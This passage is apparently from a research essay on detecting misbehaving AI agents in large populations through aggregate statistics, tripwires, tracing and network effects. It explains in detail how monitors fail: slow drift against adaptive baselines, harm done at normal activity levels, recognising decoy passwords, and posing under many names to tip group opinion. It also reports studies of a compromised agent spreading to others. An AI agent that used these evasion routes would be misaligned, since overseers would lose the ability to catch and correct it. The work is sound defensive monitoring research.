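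Real baselines move much faster than this. In the data from Richards and colleagues, GitHub agent sessions peaked at about 3,000 per day in early April 2026 and had fallen to about 840 by September. Anthropic reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Changes in record-keeping can also look like changes in behaviour. The GitHub data has a spike of 54,299 sessions over two weeks in late 2025, and 35,080 of them were requests for code review, a type that is rare at other times. Richards and colleagues suspect that GitHub briefly counted these requests as agent sessions.

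A baseline measured on one model can be useless after a switch to another. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tests a monitor that uses measurements from each step of an agent's work. When calibrated on one model and applied to another with matching tasks and tools, the monitor separated failing runs from healthy ones no better than chance and flagged 75% of the healthy ones. Recalibrated on the second model, it ranked a failing run above a healthy one about 88% of the time. This monitor evaluates individual runs, but an operator that compares a population's average with figures from the previous model faces the same problem.

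### Splitting the population into groups

The operator can gain much more by averaging over fewer agents. If it divides the population into G equal groups and averages each separately, the average that includes a deviant covers N/G agents instead of N, so the deviant's signal-to-noise ratio is √G times as large. With 100 groups of 1,000 agents, the ratio for the deviant in the example rises from 0.016 to 0.16.

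Controlling false alarms reduces this gain. With 1,000 groups and a limit of three standard deviations, chance alone would set off two or three alarms every hour. To keep the overall rate at one false alarm in 370 hours, the operator has to raise the limit as the number of groups grows. The table assumes independent, normally distributed counts and no common shocks.

| Groups | Agents per group | Limit, in standard deviations | Extra calls per hour for one deviant to reach it |
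|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 3.0 | 9,500 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 4.2 | 1,300 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 4.7 | 470 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 5.1 | 160 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 5.6 | 56 |

With 100 groups, the operator can detect a deviation about a seventh as large as before, and with 1,000 groups, about a twentieth as large. In the last row, which is per-agent monitoring, a deviant making 50 extra calls sets off the alarm in about 29% of hours, and two hours of its activity combined are seven standard deviations above normal. The heavy tails that Zheng and colleagues found would make the lower rows of the table too optimistic, because very busy but well-behaved agents are much more common than a normal distribution predicts.

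Groups also let the operator cancel a common shock, one that affects all agents equally, by subtracting the average of all the other groups from each group's average. For a group of 1,000, the noise in this difference is 0.318, almost the same as if there were no shock. One deviant then needs about 1,300 extra calls an hour to reach the limit, compared with 300,000 when the operator uses the average of the whole population.

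Shared changes in activity cancel out only to the extent that the groups being compared are alike. Zheng and colleagues found that tasks started by users follow the working day, while tasks started by automated processes are spread more evenly around the clock. A group with many automated tasks would look unusually busy every night when compared with a group that has few. Comparing groups with a similar mix of tasks avoids this problem, but it doesn't cancel changes that affect only one group, such as a customer's deadline.

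The choice of which agents to group together also matters. JMP's *Overview of the Control Chart Platform* recommends "rational subgrouping", which means choosing groups so that unusual causes are more likely to create differences between groups than within them. If a customer's faulty instructions could lead all of its agents astray, the operator should group agents by customer. In the example, 27 deviants can move the average of one group of 1,000 to its limit, but moving the whole population's average to its limit takes 190.

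Anthropic's routing error affected its platforms very unequally. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so the Google service could have been a nearly unaffected comparison group. At the time, though, these differences added to the confusion. Anthropic writes that its three bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on each platform, and that the reports did not point to any single cause. An operator benefits from a split only by measuring the same thing in each group and comparing the results.

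Monitoring small groups works less well than monitoring the overall average when deviants are numerous and scattered. Chan (2015), in *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data*, simulates 10,000 data streams, some of which shift upwards by one standard deviation. One detection rule keeps a running score for each stream and adds up the scores. On average, it takes 246.5 periods to detect a single shifted stream, 46.7 for ten, 12 for a hundred and one if they all shift. A rule that follows only the most extreme stream takes 32.7 periods for one shifted stream and 9.4 if they all shift. The two rules are about equally fast when a hundred streams shift, which is the square root of the total number of streams.

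Even the slower result for a single stream requires individual records, because the rule accumulates a score for each stream before adding the scores together. An operator with only the plain average of the 10,000 streams would need about 90,000 periods to reach a ratio of 3.

Operators may not be able to split their data this finely. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link requests from its business customers into sessions, so it analyses their agents' tool calls one at a time. To protect privacy, it also leaves out clusters with too few calls or customers. If a lone deviant agent does something unusual, its calls could easily fall into one of the excluded clusters.

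### Harm at a normal level of activity

All these calculations assume that the deviant agent changes the number the operator measures. An agent that makes its usual 46 calls an hour, but uses one of them to copy a password file, has δ = 0. Its signal-to-noise ratio is zero for any population size, period or grouping, even a group of one, so the operator can't detect it with this metric. The same is true of an agent that replaces 50 legitimate calls with forbidden ones.

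The same agent may have a δ above zero on a different metric. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) treats aggregate metrics as insufficient and proposes tracking the quality, suitability and efficiency of agents' work separately, along with how much each varies within a category. An agent that copies passwords while doing its assigned job well could still look normal on several of these measures.

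Averaging also dilutes a metric designed to respond to harm. Anthropic had a Claude model rate the riskiness of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents on a scale from 1 to 10. Most were low-risk, and Anthropic warns that such averages can obscure the most extreme uses. If every other call scored 1, one call scoring the maximum of 10 would raise the average by 0.000009. When Anthropic grouped similar calls, however, one cluster had an average risk of 6. It consisted of back doors for stealing access keys, disguised as ordinary software features. Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were tests.

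## Which other population-wide statistics can reveal one agent?

An operator can also summarise the agents' tool calls in ways that exclude most of the random variation that hides a single deviant agent in the average.

### The busiest agent

The operator could record only the highest count each hour. In the example, well-behaved agents average 46 tool calls an hour with a standard deviation of 10, and the deviant averages 96. If the counts are independent and normally distributed, the busiest of 100,000 well-behaved agents makes about 90 calls. An operator that accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each hour can set its limit at 95 calls, 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. A given well-behaved agent exceeds this limit about once in two million hours, and the deviant does so in about 54% of hours.

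Averaging each agent's calls over four hours halves the standard deviation to 5, which puts the deviant agent ten standard deviations above the mean. The operator can then raise the limit to 5.6 standard deviations, making false alarms much rarer, and still almost never miss the deviant.

Population size matters far less for the maximum than for the average. As the population grows from 100 agents to a million, the limit for the maximum rises from 3.3 to 5.3 standard deviations, or from 33 extra calls to 53. The number of extra calls one agent needs to shift the average by three standard deviations rises from 300 to 30,000. The operator doesn't need a central list of agents to find the hourly maximum, since each server can report its own highest count. The four-hour version, however, requires linking each agent's counts from one hour to the next.

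This calculation is unreliable for real usage, which does not follow a normal distribution. For the sessions that Zheng and colleagues analysed, which had a standard deviation of 29, the formula gives a limit of about 154 requests. But 1% of those sessions made 250 or more requests, and each would set off the alarm.

The operator could instead set the limit from past records, which would correct the false-alarm rate but not restore the power to detect. Suppose that beyond 250 requests, the share of sessions above a level x falls in proportion to 1/x². One session in two million would then exceed about 35,000 requests, and 50 extra requests would bring a session hardly any closer to that level.

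*Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) gives the general reason. It shows that the limits of detection depend on how much more probable an extreme value is for a deviant than for a well-behaved agent. This is a likelihood ratio, evaluated far out in the tail of the well-behaved distribution. With normally distributed counts, a count of 95 is about 150,000 times as probable for the deviant as for a well-behaved agent. With the 1/x² tail, 50 extra requests make a count of 35,000 only 0.4% more probable.

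### Many weak deviants

The maximum also performs poorly when several hundred agents each do slightly too much. Donoho and Jin developed a test called higher criticism for deviations that are too few to move the average and too weak to stand out individually. The idea comes from the statistician John Tukey, who in 1976 told his students about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

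Applied to agents, the test counts how many exceed a limit, subtracts the number expected by chance, and divides the difference by the standard deviation that chance alone would produce. It repeats this for many limits and keeps the largest result. The table shows why one limit isn't enough, for 100,000 agents with normally distributed counts.

| | 1 deviant, 50 extra calls | 300 deviants, 20 extra calls each | 3,000 deviants, 5 extra calls each |
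|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the average, in standard deviations | 0.016 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| Chance that a deviant exceeds 95 calls | 54% | 44% | 2% |
| Rise in the number of agents above 81 calls, in standard deviations | 0.2 | 4.1 | 0.7 |

In the middle column, about 23 well-behaved agents and 20 deviants make more than 81 calls. Donoho and Jin find that in very large populations, the best limit for weak deviants is twice the deviation above the mean, which here would be 40 calls above it. Few deviants exceed that limit, but as the limit rises, the number of well-behaved agents above it falls even faster.

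They also work out what no test can do. Write the number of deviants as N^(1−β) and the shift of each one as √(2r ln N) standard deviations. As N grows, reliable detection requires r to exceed

- β − ½, if β is between ½ and ¾;
- (1 − √(1−β))², if β is between ¾ and 1.

Higher criticism works everywhere above this boundary, even when the number of deviants and the size of their shift are unknown. The next table gives the boundary in extra calls for a population of 100,000 agents.

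| Deviants | Extra calls each, best possible test | Extra calls each, maximum only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 48 |
| 10 | 27 | 27 |
| 100 | 15 | 18 |
| 200 | 10 | 15 |

These figures are rough, because the theory describes very large N and Donoho and Jin warn that populations may have to be enormous for a test to work close to the boundary. But they show that higher criticism is useful only when there are more than about 18 deviants (the fourth root of N). With fewer, the maximum does as well as any test, so an operator looking for a single agent gains nothing from higher criticism.

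Higher criticism could even make a lone deviant harder to detect. The most extreme well-behaved agent sometimes produces a very large higher-criticism score by chance, so Donoho and Jin propose a variant that ignores any limit that a well-behaved agent has less than a one-in-N chance of exceeding. A lone deviant with 96 calls falls in the range this variant ignores.

The operator can calculate all of these statistics from an anonymous histogram of calls per agent, so aggregate telemetry that includes the histogram is much more informative than telemetry that includes only the mean. The operator still has to know what the histogram looks like without deviants. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) reviews versions for other distributions, including cases where deviants vary more than other agents.

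### A change in an unknown few

If the operator keeps separate records, it can also accumulate evidence over time. It doesn't know which agents will change or when, so it needs a rule that combines many data streams. The statistician Yajun Mei proposed running a cumulative-sum chart on every stream and adding up the scores. *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection* (2014) notes that this method is asymptotically optimal whichever streams change, provided the distributions before and after the change are known. The guarantee applies as false alarms become extremely rare, and at practical settings the sum can be slow to detect a change.

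In *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, Xie and Siegmund (2013) compared several rules by simulating 100 streams, some of which shifted upwards by one standard deviation. They set each rule to give a false alarm about once in 5,000 readings. The table shows the average number of readings before detection.

| Streams that shift | Highest single score | Mei's sum | Xie and Siegmund's mixture |
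|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 53.2 | 31.6 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Mei's sum is slow to detect a change in one stream because the other 99 add their random scores to the total. The mixture rule discounts weak evidence, using a guess about what share of streams will change, here 10%. Each stream contributes log(0.9 + 0.1eˣ), where x measures the evidence that it has changed. Evidence of 1 therefore contributes only 0.16, while evidence of 10 contributes 7.7.

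An operator who can't guess what share of streams will shift can run two versions of the statistic at once, one tuned to a few streams and one to many. In Xie and Siegmund's simulation of 400 streams, this cut the delay in detecting a shift of 1.5 standard deviations in a single stream from 23.3 readings to 17.8.

The rule that follows the highest score is again the best of the three for detecting a lone deviant, and its detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of streams. By Xie and Siegmund's first-order approximation, the rule would take about 40 hours to detect a deviant making ten extra calls an hour in a population of 100,000, and about two hours to detect one making 50 extra calls an hour.

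### Baselines that follow the population

These calculations assume that well-behaved agents don't change, but agents that learn from one another do. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) found this in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* when they monitored what agents answer instead of how active they are. Their monitor sends the agents the same questions at regular intervals, converts the answers into vectors, and measures how far apart the answers are between agents and over time. It then reduces these distances to one number per time step for the whole system. An alarm goes off when that number is too far from its baseline, typically more than three standard deviations.

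In the main experiment, five agents running on the language model GPT-4o-mini questioned one another and stored the replies in memory. Ten of the 50 questions had answers that changed over time. With a baseline fixed early in the run, the chart raised repeated alarms as the agents learned, although none was misbehaving. A baseline calculated from the latest 200 readings avoided most of these false alarms.

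The researchers then made one agent reply with a planted phrase up to 75% of the time. When the agent reached that rate within ten steps, the chart raised several alarms in a row. When the agent took 800 steps to reach it, the baseline gradually shifted too, and the monitored number stayed mostly inside the band while the other agents' accuracy slowly declined.

In a similar calculation for one agent's tool calls, a deviant that adds its 50 calls within ten hours barely moves its baseline, which is its average over the previous 200 hours, and ends up almost five standard deviations above it. If it adds the calls evenly over 800 hours, it is never more than about 6 calls, or 0.6 standard deviations, above that baseline.

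One agent in five is a large share of a population, so Helm and colleagues also simulated up to 100,000 agents, replacing the language model with a simple lookup rule. In one setting, 100 slow deviants planted their phrase in the memories of 57% of the other agents, but the chart raised alarms only 0.65 times as often as in matching runs without deviants. In a setting with 50 questions instead of 500, a single deviant reached every other agent, and in populations of 1,000 or more the alarm rate rose to 1.4 to 1.8 times its usual level. Even at 1.8 times the usual rate, more than half of the alarms would have occurred without the deviant.

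In populations of more than 100, the monitor questioned a panel of 100 agents, and the researchers made sure that the panel included a deviant. A random panel of 100 from 100,000 agents would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of including a particular deviant, although it could still detect the phrase in agents that had copied it.

Helm and colleagues prove that a sufficiently slow attack can always evade a monitor with an adaptive baseline, given enough deviants and some regularity conditions. A cumulative-sum chart has the same weakness if it also takes its baseline from recent data. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and catch every adversary. Their proof assumes that the deviants have unlimited time, but few agents do when most tasks end within minutes. A slow attack needs agents that run for a long time or pass on their memories. The operator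 can also keep a fixed baseline for behaviour that legitimate learning should never produce.

### Counts that are normally zero

A total alone can reveal a single agent if it counts something that almost never happens in a well-behaved population, such as connections to an address that no legitimate task uses. Suppose 100,000 well-behaved agents together produce an average of 0.01 such events an hour, or one per agent every ten million hours. The total is then zero in 99% of hours, so even one event from a misbehaving agent stands out.

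The formula for the average's signal-to-noise ratio, δ/(σ√N), also applies here. If each agent has a small probability q of causing the event in a given hour, σ is about √q, and a deviant that causes one event has δ = 1. The ratio is then 1/√(Nq). With an expected total Nq of 0.01, the ratio is 10, compared with 0.016 for the deviant's 50 extra calls. N is the same in both cases, but the well-behaved agents add almost no variation to the event count. Heavy tails in their ordinary workload don't affect this count because it doesn't include ordinary work.

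The maximum also works partly for this reason. The number of agents above 95 calls is a total, and its expected value in a well-behaved population is 0.05. When an activity's total is noisy, an operator can count only the extreme cases instead. If those are rare, the count will almost always be zero.

The probability that a single event came from a deviant depends on how common deviants are. An expected total of 0.01 an hour means about 88 false alarms a year. If a deviant triggers the event in one hour out of 1,000, about 9% of alarms come from deviants. With an expected total of 0.0001 an hour, the share rises to about 91%.

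It is hard to keep the expected total that low. The 100,000 agents make about 4.6 million calls an hour, so an expected total of 0.01 allows one accidental trigger in 460 million calls. If a logging fault mislabels one call in a million, the operator will see four or five false events an hour, and one more will not stand out. A larger population makes the requirement stricter, because Nq grows with N.

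The operator can also create an event with a baseline near zero by planting a tripwire. A tripwire is a decoy that no legitimate task requires, such as a fake password stored beside real ones. The alert should go off when an agent uses the password, not when it reads the file, because a well-behaved agent searching a folder may open everything in it.

A tripwire detects only deviants that touch it. Suppose a folder holds 20 real passwords and five fake ones that trigger an alert when used. A deviant that tries one password at random triggers the alert 20% of the time, and one that tries three does so about half the time. A deviant that recognises the fakes, or does its damage without passwords, never triggers it.

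The total shows that some agent used a fake password, but not which one. If the operator gives each agent a different fake password, the password identifies the agent that received it. The operator then learns which agent leaked it without watching any agent's ordinary work.

### Tracing a known agent

Averages can reveal an individual in another way if there are enough of them. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed this with pooled DNA. At each of several hundred thousand places in the genome where people commonly differ, they compared a known person's DNA with the average for the mixture and the average for a reference population. If Y is the person's value (0, ½ or 1), M the mixture's average and P the reference average, the score at that place is

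|Y − P| − |Y − M|.

The score is positive if the person is closer to the mixture than to the reference. One score reveals almost nothing, but the total over all the places can settle whether the person's DNA is in the mixture. In laboratory mixtures of more than 40 people, including some in which a person supplied only about 0.2% of the DNA, the method identified every contributor and flagged no one else. Geneticists had assumed that pooled figures hid individuals. Because of this finding, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, which fund such research, restricted access to these figures.

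In an average over N members, a single member's signal-to-noise ratio is only about 1/√N, as with tool calls. Combining m independent features raises the ratio to about √(m/N). Visscher and Hill (2009) confirm in *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies* that the power to trace someone depends on m/N. With an accurate reference, m/N must be about 6 for an 80% chance of detection at a 5% false-alarm rate, and about 50 for a 99% chance at a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

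In a population of 100,000 agents, those ratios mean 600,000 and 5 million independent features. An operator could collect 600,000 averages in a day by recording about 420 different totals every minute, but these averages would be far from independent. An agent that edits a program usually also runs it, and its activity in one minute resembles its activity in the minute before. Visscher and Hill estimate that the whole human genome supplies only about 50,000 independent features.

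The reference also has to match the population. In one of Visscher and Hill's simulations, with a reference group of 100 and a test group of 10,000, Homer and colleagues' statistic wrongly placed 99.9% of outsiders in the test group. Visscher and Hill's proposed regression test kept the error rate near the intended 5%. *Needles in the Haystack* (Braun, Rowe and colleagues, 2009) also found the original test hard to calibrate because it is sensitive to its assumptions. For agents, a change in the mix of tasks could easily produce the same kind of error.

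Noise in the averages makes tracing harder but does not prevent it. *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts* (Dwork, Smith and colleagues, 2015) describes a test that works even if the published averages are substantially distorted. It multiplies each of the target's features by the corresponding average, adds up the products, and subtracts the same sum for one random outsider. A large difference indicates that the target was in the group. With such distorted averages and only one outsider for comparison, the number of features must grow roughly with the square of the group size, which would be ten billion for 100,000 agents. More accurate averages and a larger reference group reduce that number.

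All these methods need the target's own features in advance, so they can't find a misbehaving agent that nobody has described. An operator who already knows an agent's actions from another source can use these methods to check whether that agent was part of the population. This could be useful after an incident, for instance if a victim's server logs recorded what the attacking agent did.

### Noise that hides individuals

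Results like these are one reason to publish statistics with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that nobody can infer much about any one contributor. A procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in a single agent's record, no possible result is more than e^ε times as probable with one dataset as with the other. Procedures usually achieve this by adding random noise, and a smaller ε means more noise.

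This guarantee limits detection. *A statistical framework for differential privacy* (2008) proves that when a test uses the published results to distinguish two possible values of one record, its detection probability is at most e^ε times its false-alarm rate. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) adds a second bound, which matters for larger ε. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the operator's chance of detecting the deviant is at most 5.5% for ε = 0.1, 14% for ε = 1, 37% for ε = 2 and 98% for ε = 4.

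*Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) works backward from a given detection performance to the smallest ε that permits it. An 80% chance of detection with a 5% false-alarm rate requires an ε of at least 2.8. A 99% chance with a false-alarm rate of one in a million requires at least 13.8, at which point the privacy guarantee protects almost nothing.

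Differential privacy makes single agents harder to find but barely affects the detection of larger groups. Suppose the operator publishes the average number of calls per agent with ε = 1 and counts at most 200 calls for any agent. The added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.003 calls, compared with 0.032 for the average before the noise is added. The operator can still detect about 190 deviant agents making 50 extra calls each.

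A tripwire count does much worse. With ε = 1, the usual noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 events. If the operator sets the limit so that noise alone causes an alarm in 1% of hours, one use of the fake password raises the chance of an alarm to only 2.7%. Raising it above 50% takes four uses in the same hour.

More data doesn't solve this problem. *The Test of Tests* (2023) shows that a population-wide test with 80% power at the 5% level can be made private at ε = 1 with at most five times the data. But the limit on detecting one record doesn't depend on N, so adding well-behaved agents can't raise that limit. There is also little room to compromise by adding less noise, because Dwork and colleagues find that the noise needed to defeat their tracing test is nearly as much as differential privacy requires.

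The same trade-off arises for written summaries of how people use AI. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) explains that, without protection, a single conversation can strongly influence how a program groups conversations and what it writes about a group. This influence is a privacy leak, but it also gives an operator a chance to notice one strange conversation. *Urania* (2025) presents a system that removes both the leak and the operator's chance to notice by adding noise to the grouping and to a count of keywords in each group. A language model then writes the summary from the most common keywords.

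An operator can keep tripwire alerts out of any such system and apply the noise to everything else. Legitimate tasks never use the decoys that trigger these alerts, so an exact count of the alerts reveals almost nothing about well-behaved agents or the people they work for.

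## When can one agent change what the whole population does?

An agent that gives orders to other agents or recruits them can change a population's averages far more than its own activity would. The L/N bound does not cover such an agent, because the bound assumes that the others respond only to an average that weights every agent equally. Laurière (2025), in *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games*, names two assumptions behind the standard theory. Homogeneity means that all players have the same dynamics and costs. Anonymity means that each player responds only to the overall distribution of the others, not to who they are. The L/N bound does not require homogeneity, so an agent can have unusual influence only if anonymity fails.

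### Unequal weight

In the server example, suppose that some agents run much larger tests than others, so that waiting time depends on a weighted average,

m = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_N a_N,

with weights that add up to 1. When agent i starts its tests, m rises by wᵢ and every other agent's payoff changes by at most L·wᵢ. With equal weights of 1/N, this is the old bound.

The weights also determine how noisy m is. If the agents vary independently, m has standard deviation σ√(Σwᵢ²). A plain average of n agents has standard deviation σ/√n, so m is as noisy as a plain average of

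n = 1/Σwᵢ²

agents. This is the effective population size.

If one of 100,000 agents carries 10% of the weight and the rest share the other 90% equally, the sum of the squared weights is just over 0.01. The effective population size is therefore just under 100, and it stays below 100 however many agents the operator adds. With L at ten minutes, the heavy agent adds one minute to every other agent's wait when it runs its tests, instead of the six milliseconds it would add if all agents had equal weight.

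With σ = 0.5, the standard deviation of m is 0.05, and the heavy agent's switch moves m by twice that. An ordinary agent becomes even harder to detect because its switch moves m by 0.000009, about 35 times less relative to the noise than with equal weights.

The effective population size describes the noise but not how far one agent can move m. A hundred equal agents also have an effective size of 100, and none of them can move m by more than 1%. The operator therefore needs to know the largest weight too. It also has to measure the right average. If it records the share of agents running tests instead of the load on the servers, the heavy agent counts for 1/N like any other.

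Weights can also depend on who is observing, since an agent may give more attention to some colleagues than to others. Huang, Caines and Malhamé extend the mean-field method to this case in *A Locality Generalization of the NCE (Mean Field) Principle*, where each agent responds to the combined effect of the others on that agent.

### Major players

A major player is an agent whose influence does not shrink as the population grows. Firoozi (2020), in *LQG Mean Field Games with a Major Agent*, credits Huang with introducing mean-field games with one major player and many minor ones in 2010. In Laurière's version, a minor player's next state depends on its own state and action, on the population's distribution, and directly on the major player's state and action, with no factor of 1/N reducing the major player's influence.

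For example, a planning agent might send instructions to N workers. Each worker runs the tests with probability 0.3 by default and 0.7 if the planner asks for more testing. The planner's request raises the average from 0.3 to 0.7 whether there are 100 workers or 100,000. With 100,000 workers, that increase is more than 270 times the ordinary variation in the average, so the operator would notice it immediately. But the operator couldn't tell from the average alone whether the planner's request or a common shock, such as a model update, had caused it.

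The population's average can also no longer be predicted in advance, because it now depends on what happens to the major player. *A Probabilistic Approach to Mean Field Games with Major and Minor Players* (2014) notes that this player's influence does not average out even with infinitely many minor players.

Unlike an ordinary agent, the planner has a motive to steer the population. In *Mean Field LQG Games with Mass Behavior Responsive to A Major Player*, Nguyen and Huang study a major player whose actions can change both its own state and the mean field, so it must consider both when it chooses an action. Laurière distinguishes two versions of this game. In the first, everyone chooses at once and nobody can gain by switching alone. In the second, a leader commits to a strategy and the rest respond, which is closer to how a planner and its workers interact.

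The rest of the theory still holds if the modeller treats the major player separately, and each minor player remains negligible. *Finite State Mean Field Games with Major and Minor Players* (2016), prompted by a model of computer owners facing cyberattacks, proves that strategies from the infinite-population game are still approximately an equilibrium in a large finite one.

### Hubs in a network

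Many agents respond only to the agents they communicate with. If an agent follows the average of its four contacts, each contact accounts for a quarter of what it observes, whether the population is 100 or a million. Laurière explains that the usual infinite-population limit for games on networks needs a dense network, in which the share of the population each agent is in contact with does not approach zero as the population grows. A network where each agent has four contacts doesn't meet this condition.

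If every agent follows the average of its contacts, an agent has 1/d of the direct influence on a contact that has d contacts. The sum of these shares over all its contacts is the agent's total direct influence, which averages 1 across the population. A hub with 100 contacts, each of which has four contacts including the hub, has a total of 25.

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, measured how much hubs, the agents with the most contacts, matter in the naming game. In this game, two agents meet, each picks one of two words, and both score points if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. The researchers simulated 10,000 agents using tables of choice probabilities taken from four older models, which took less computation than querying a language model at every meeting. In one network, agents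 had between four and 100 contacts. An agent in the best-connected 2.5% took part, on average, in almost 13 times as many meetings as one in the least-connected half.

The researchers started with every agent using the same word, then made some agents always use the other word. They searched for the smallest share of these committed agents that converted the population in at least half of the runs. The table gives the medians.

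| Position of the committed agents | Network with large hubs | Network with few hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected agents | 34.9% | 15.4% |

Even at the hubs, 2.6% is 260 agents rather than one. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was the exception. When its agents had settled on the word that the model tends to abandon, between one and 32 committed agents were enough to change the word in six of nine word pairs. Those conventions were already fragile, and in some other Llama runs agents abandoned the established word without any committed agents. In the most resistant cases, at least 95% of the population had to be committed.

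When committed agents were placed at random, most of the models were easier to convert on a network than when every agent could meet every other. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the median share of committed agents needed to displace the favoured word fell from 29% to 13% when each agent had only four contacts. For Llama, however, it rose from 24% to 31%.

### Spread from a single agent

A deviant agent can also recruit others, for instance by leaving instructions in a file that they will read. *Agent Smith* (2024) found in simulations that one compromised agent could reach almost all the others exponentially fast, and derived a simple principle for deciding whether a defence can contain the spread.

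How far deviance spreads depends mainly on R, the average number of other agents that each deviant converts before it finishes. The expected number of new deviants is R in the first round, R² in the second, and so on. If R is below 1, the spread always dies out, after reaching 1/(1 − R) agents on average. With R = 0.9, that is ten agents, including the original one.

If R is above 1, the number of deviants can grow exponentially, but the spread can also die out by chance if the first few deviants convert nobody. If the number of conversions per deviant follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, the spread from one seed dies out 69% of the time for R = 1.2, 42% for R = 1.5 and 20% for R = 2. With ten seeds instead of one, the chance that the spread dies out at R = 1.2 falls from 69% to 2%.

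A group that doubles every hour grows from 1 to 190 in 7.6 hours. In the tool-call example, 190 deviants are enough to move the average of 100,000 agents by three standard deviations. With a common shock of one call per hour, a shift of three standard deviations requires about 6,000 deviants, but the group reaches that size only five hours later. It would include the whole population after about 17 hours if its growth never slowed. Monitoring average activity is therefore much better at revealing a spreading deviation than a lone deviant, although the warning comes hours after the start.

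This growth is compatible with Huang and colleagues' result that one agent's effect on any other is of order 1/N over a fixed period. After t hours of doubling, the chance that the deviants have converted a particular agent is roughly 2ᵗ/N. For any fixed t, this chance shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but it doubles every hour, so a population ten times as large reaches the same chance only 3.3 hours later.

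The usual mean-field equation for such a process is

dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x),

where x is the share of deviants and r is their initial growth rate. In an infinite population, one seed is a share of zero, and if x starts at zero it stays there forever. If the modeller starts x at 1/N instead, the equation predicts that the spread always succeeds and always takes off at the same time. In the random process with R = 2, a fifth of the seeds come to nothing, and the timing of the rest depends on the luck of the first few conversions. Once there are a few hundred deviants, their individual luck mostly averages out and the equation becomes accurate. Adding well-behaved agents doesn't remove the randomness at the start, because the number of deviants still begins at one.

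Chance matters less in large populations if all the agents start undecided. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied the naming game in populations of different sizes. In small populations, a word that gained an early lead by luck often won. For one pair of words and OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of runs that settled on the favoured word rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100% as the population grew. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

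### Tipping points

In the calculation with R, a single deviant can convert others by itself. If agents instead change their behaviour only when enough others already have, a small group can have almost no effect or a very large one.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested this with nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, on subjects from immigration to cats and dogs. In each group of 50 agents, they repeatedly picked one, showed it the current opinions of all the others, and asked which of the two opinions it supported. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds.

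Let m be the share of agents that support opinion A minus the share that support B, so that it runs from −1 to 1. For almost all models and pairs, the probability that an agent chose A closely followed

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures conformity, and h measures the model's own preference for A. The same formula describes magnets, in which each atom tends to align with the average of the others and with an outside field.

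With β = 2 and h = 0.1, for instance, an agent facing an evenly split group chooses A 60% of the time. If all the others support B, it chooses A only 3% of the time. The group can settle wherever m = tanh(β(m + h)), and in this case there are two stable solutions, one with 99% support for A and one with about 3%. A group can therefore remain at B even though each agent slightly prefers A. De Marzo and colleagues show that this is possible when β is above 1 and h lies between plus and minus

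√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) · artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 the limit is 0.27. More than 60% of the opinion pairs met this condition for Google's Gemma 3 27B, as did about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 model and 30% for GPT-5 mini.

To find the tipping points, the researchers added stubborn agents that never change their opinion. The group switches opinion when the number of stubborn agents per regular agent, z, exceeds a threshold that depends only on β and h. In the example above, the formula gives a threshold of 0.28 for moving a group from A to B, or about 14 stubborn agents for every 50 regular ones. Moving it back to A takes only five or six, because the regular agents already prefer A. The thresholds in the experiments were close to the predicted ones.

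A change in a population's opinion can outlast the agents that caused it. In one demonstration, 35 stubborn agents converted a group of 50 regular agents, which kept the new opinion after the researchers removed the stubborn ones. In another, on renewable energy, 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. An operator that finds and stops the misbehaving agents might also have to reset the agents they influenced.

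De Marzo and colleagues report that in some cases, fewer than 10% adversarial agents were enough to tip the population. But the threshold is a share of the population, so larger populations take more adversarial agents to tip. A threshold of 5% means three agents in a group of 50 and 5,000 in a population of 100,000. One agent can tip a large population only if the population is already very close to the threshold, or if the agent can make itself look like many. The agents in these experiments respond to the opinions they see, so one that posts under 15 names counts as 15 agents.

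The main experiments used small groups in which every agent saw all the others and only had to state an opinion. The researchers also tested a few cases with lists of up to 500 agents, and found that conformity stayed the same or rose slightly while the models' own preferences weakened. Rewording the prompt changed whether some opinion pairs had one stable state or two. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls social simulation with language models still unreliable because the agents behave inconsistently. The existence of tipping points therefore seems better supported than any particular threshold. Agents working on a program can also run it to see whether it fails, which might make them rely less on the majority's opinion.

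### Adversaries

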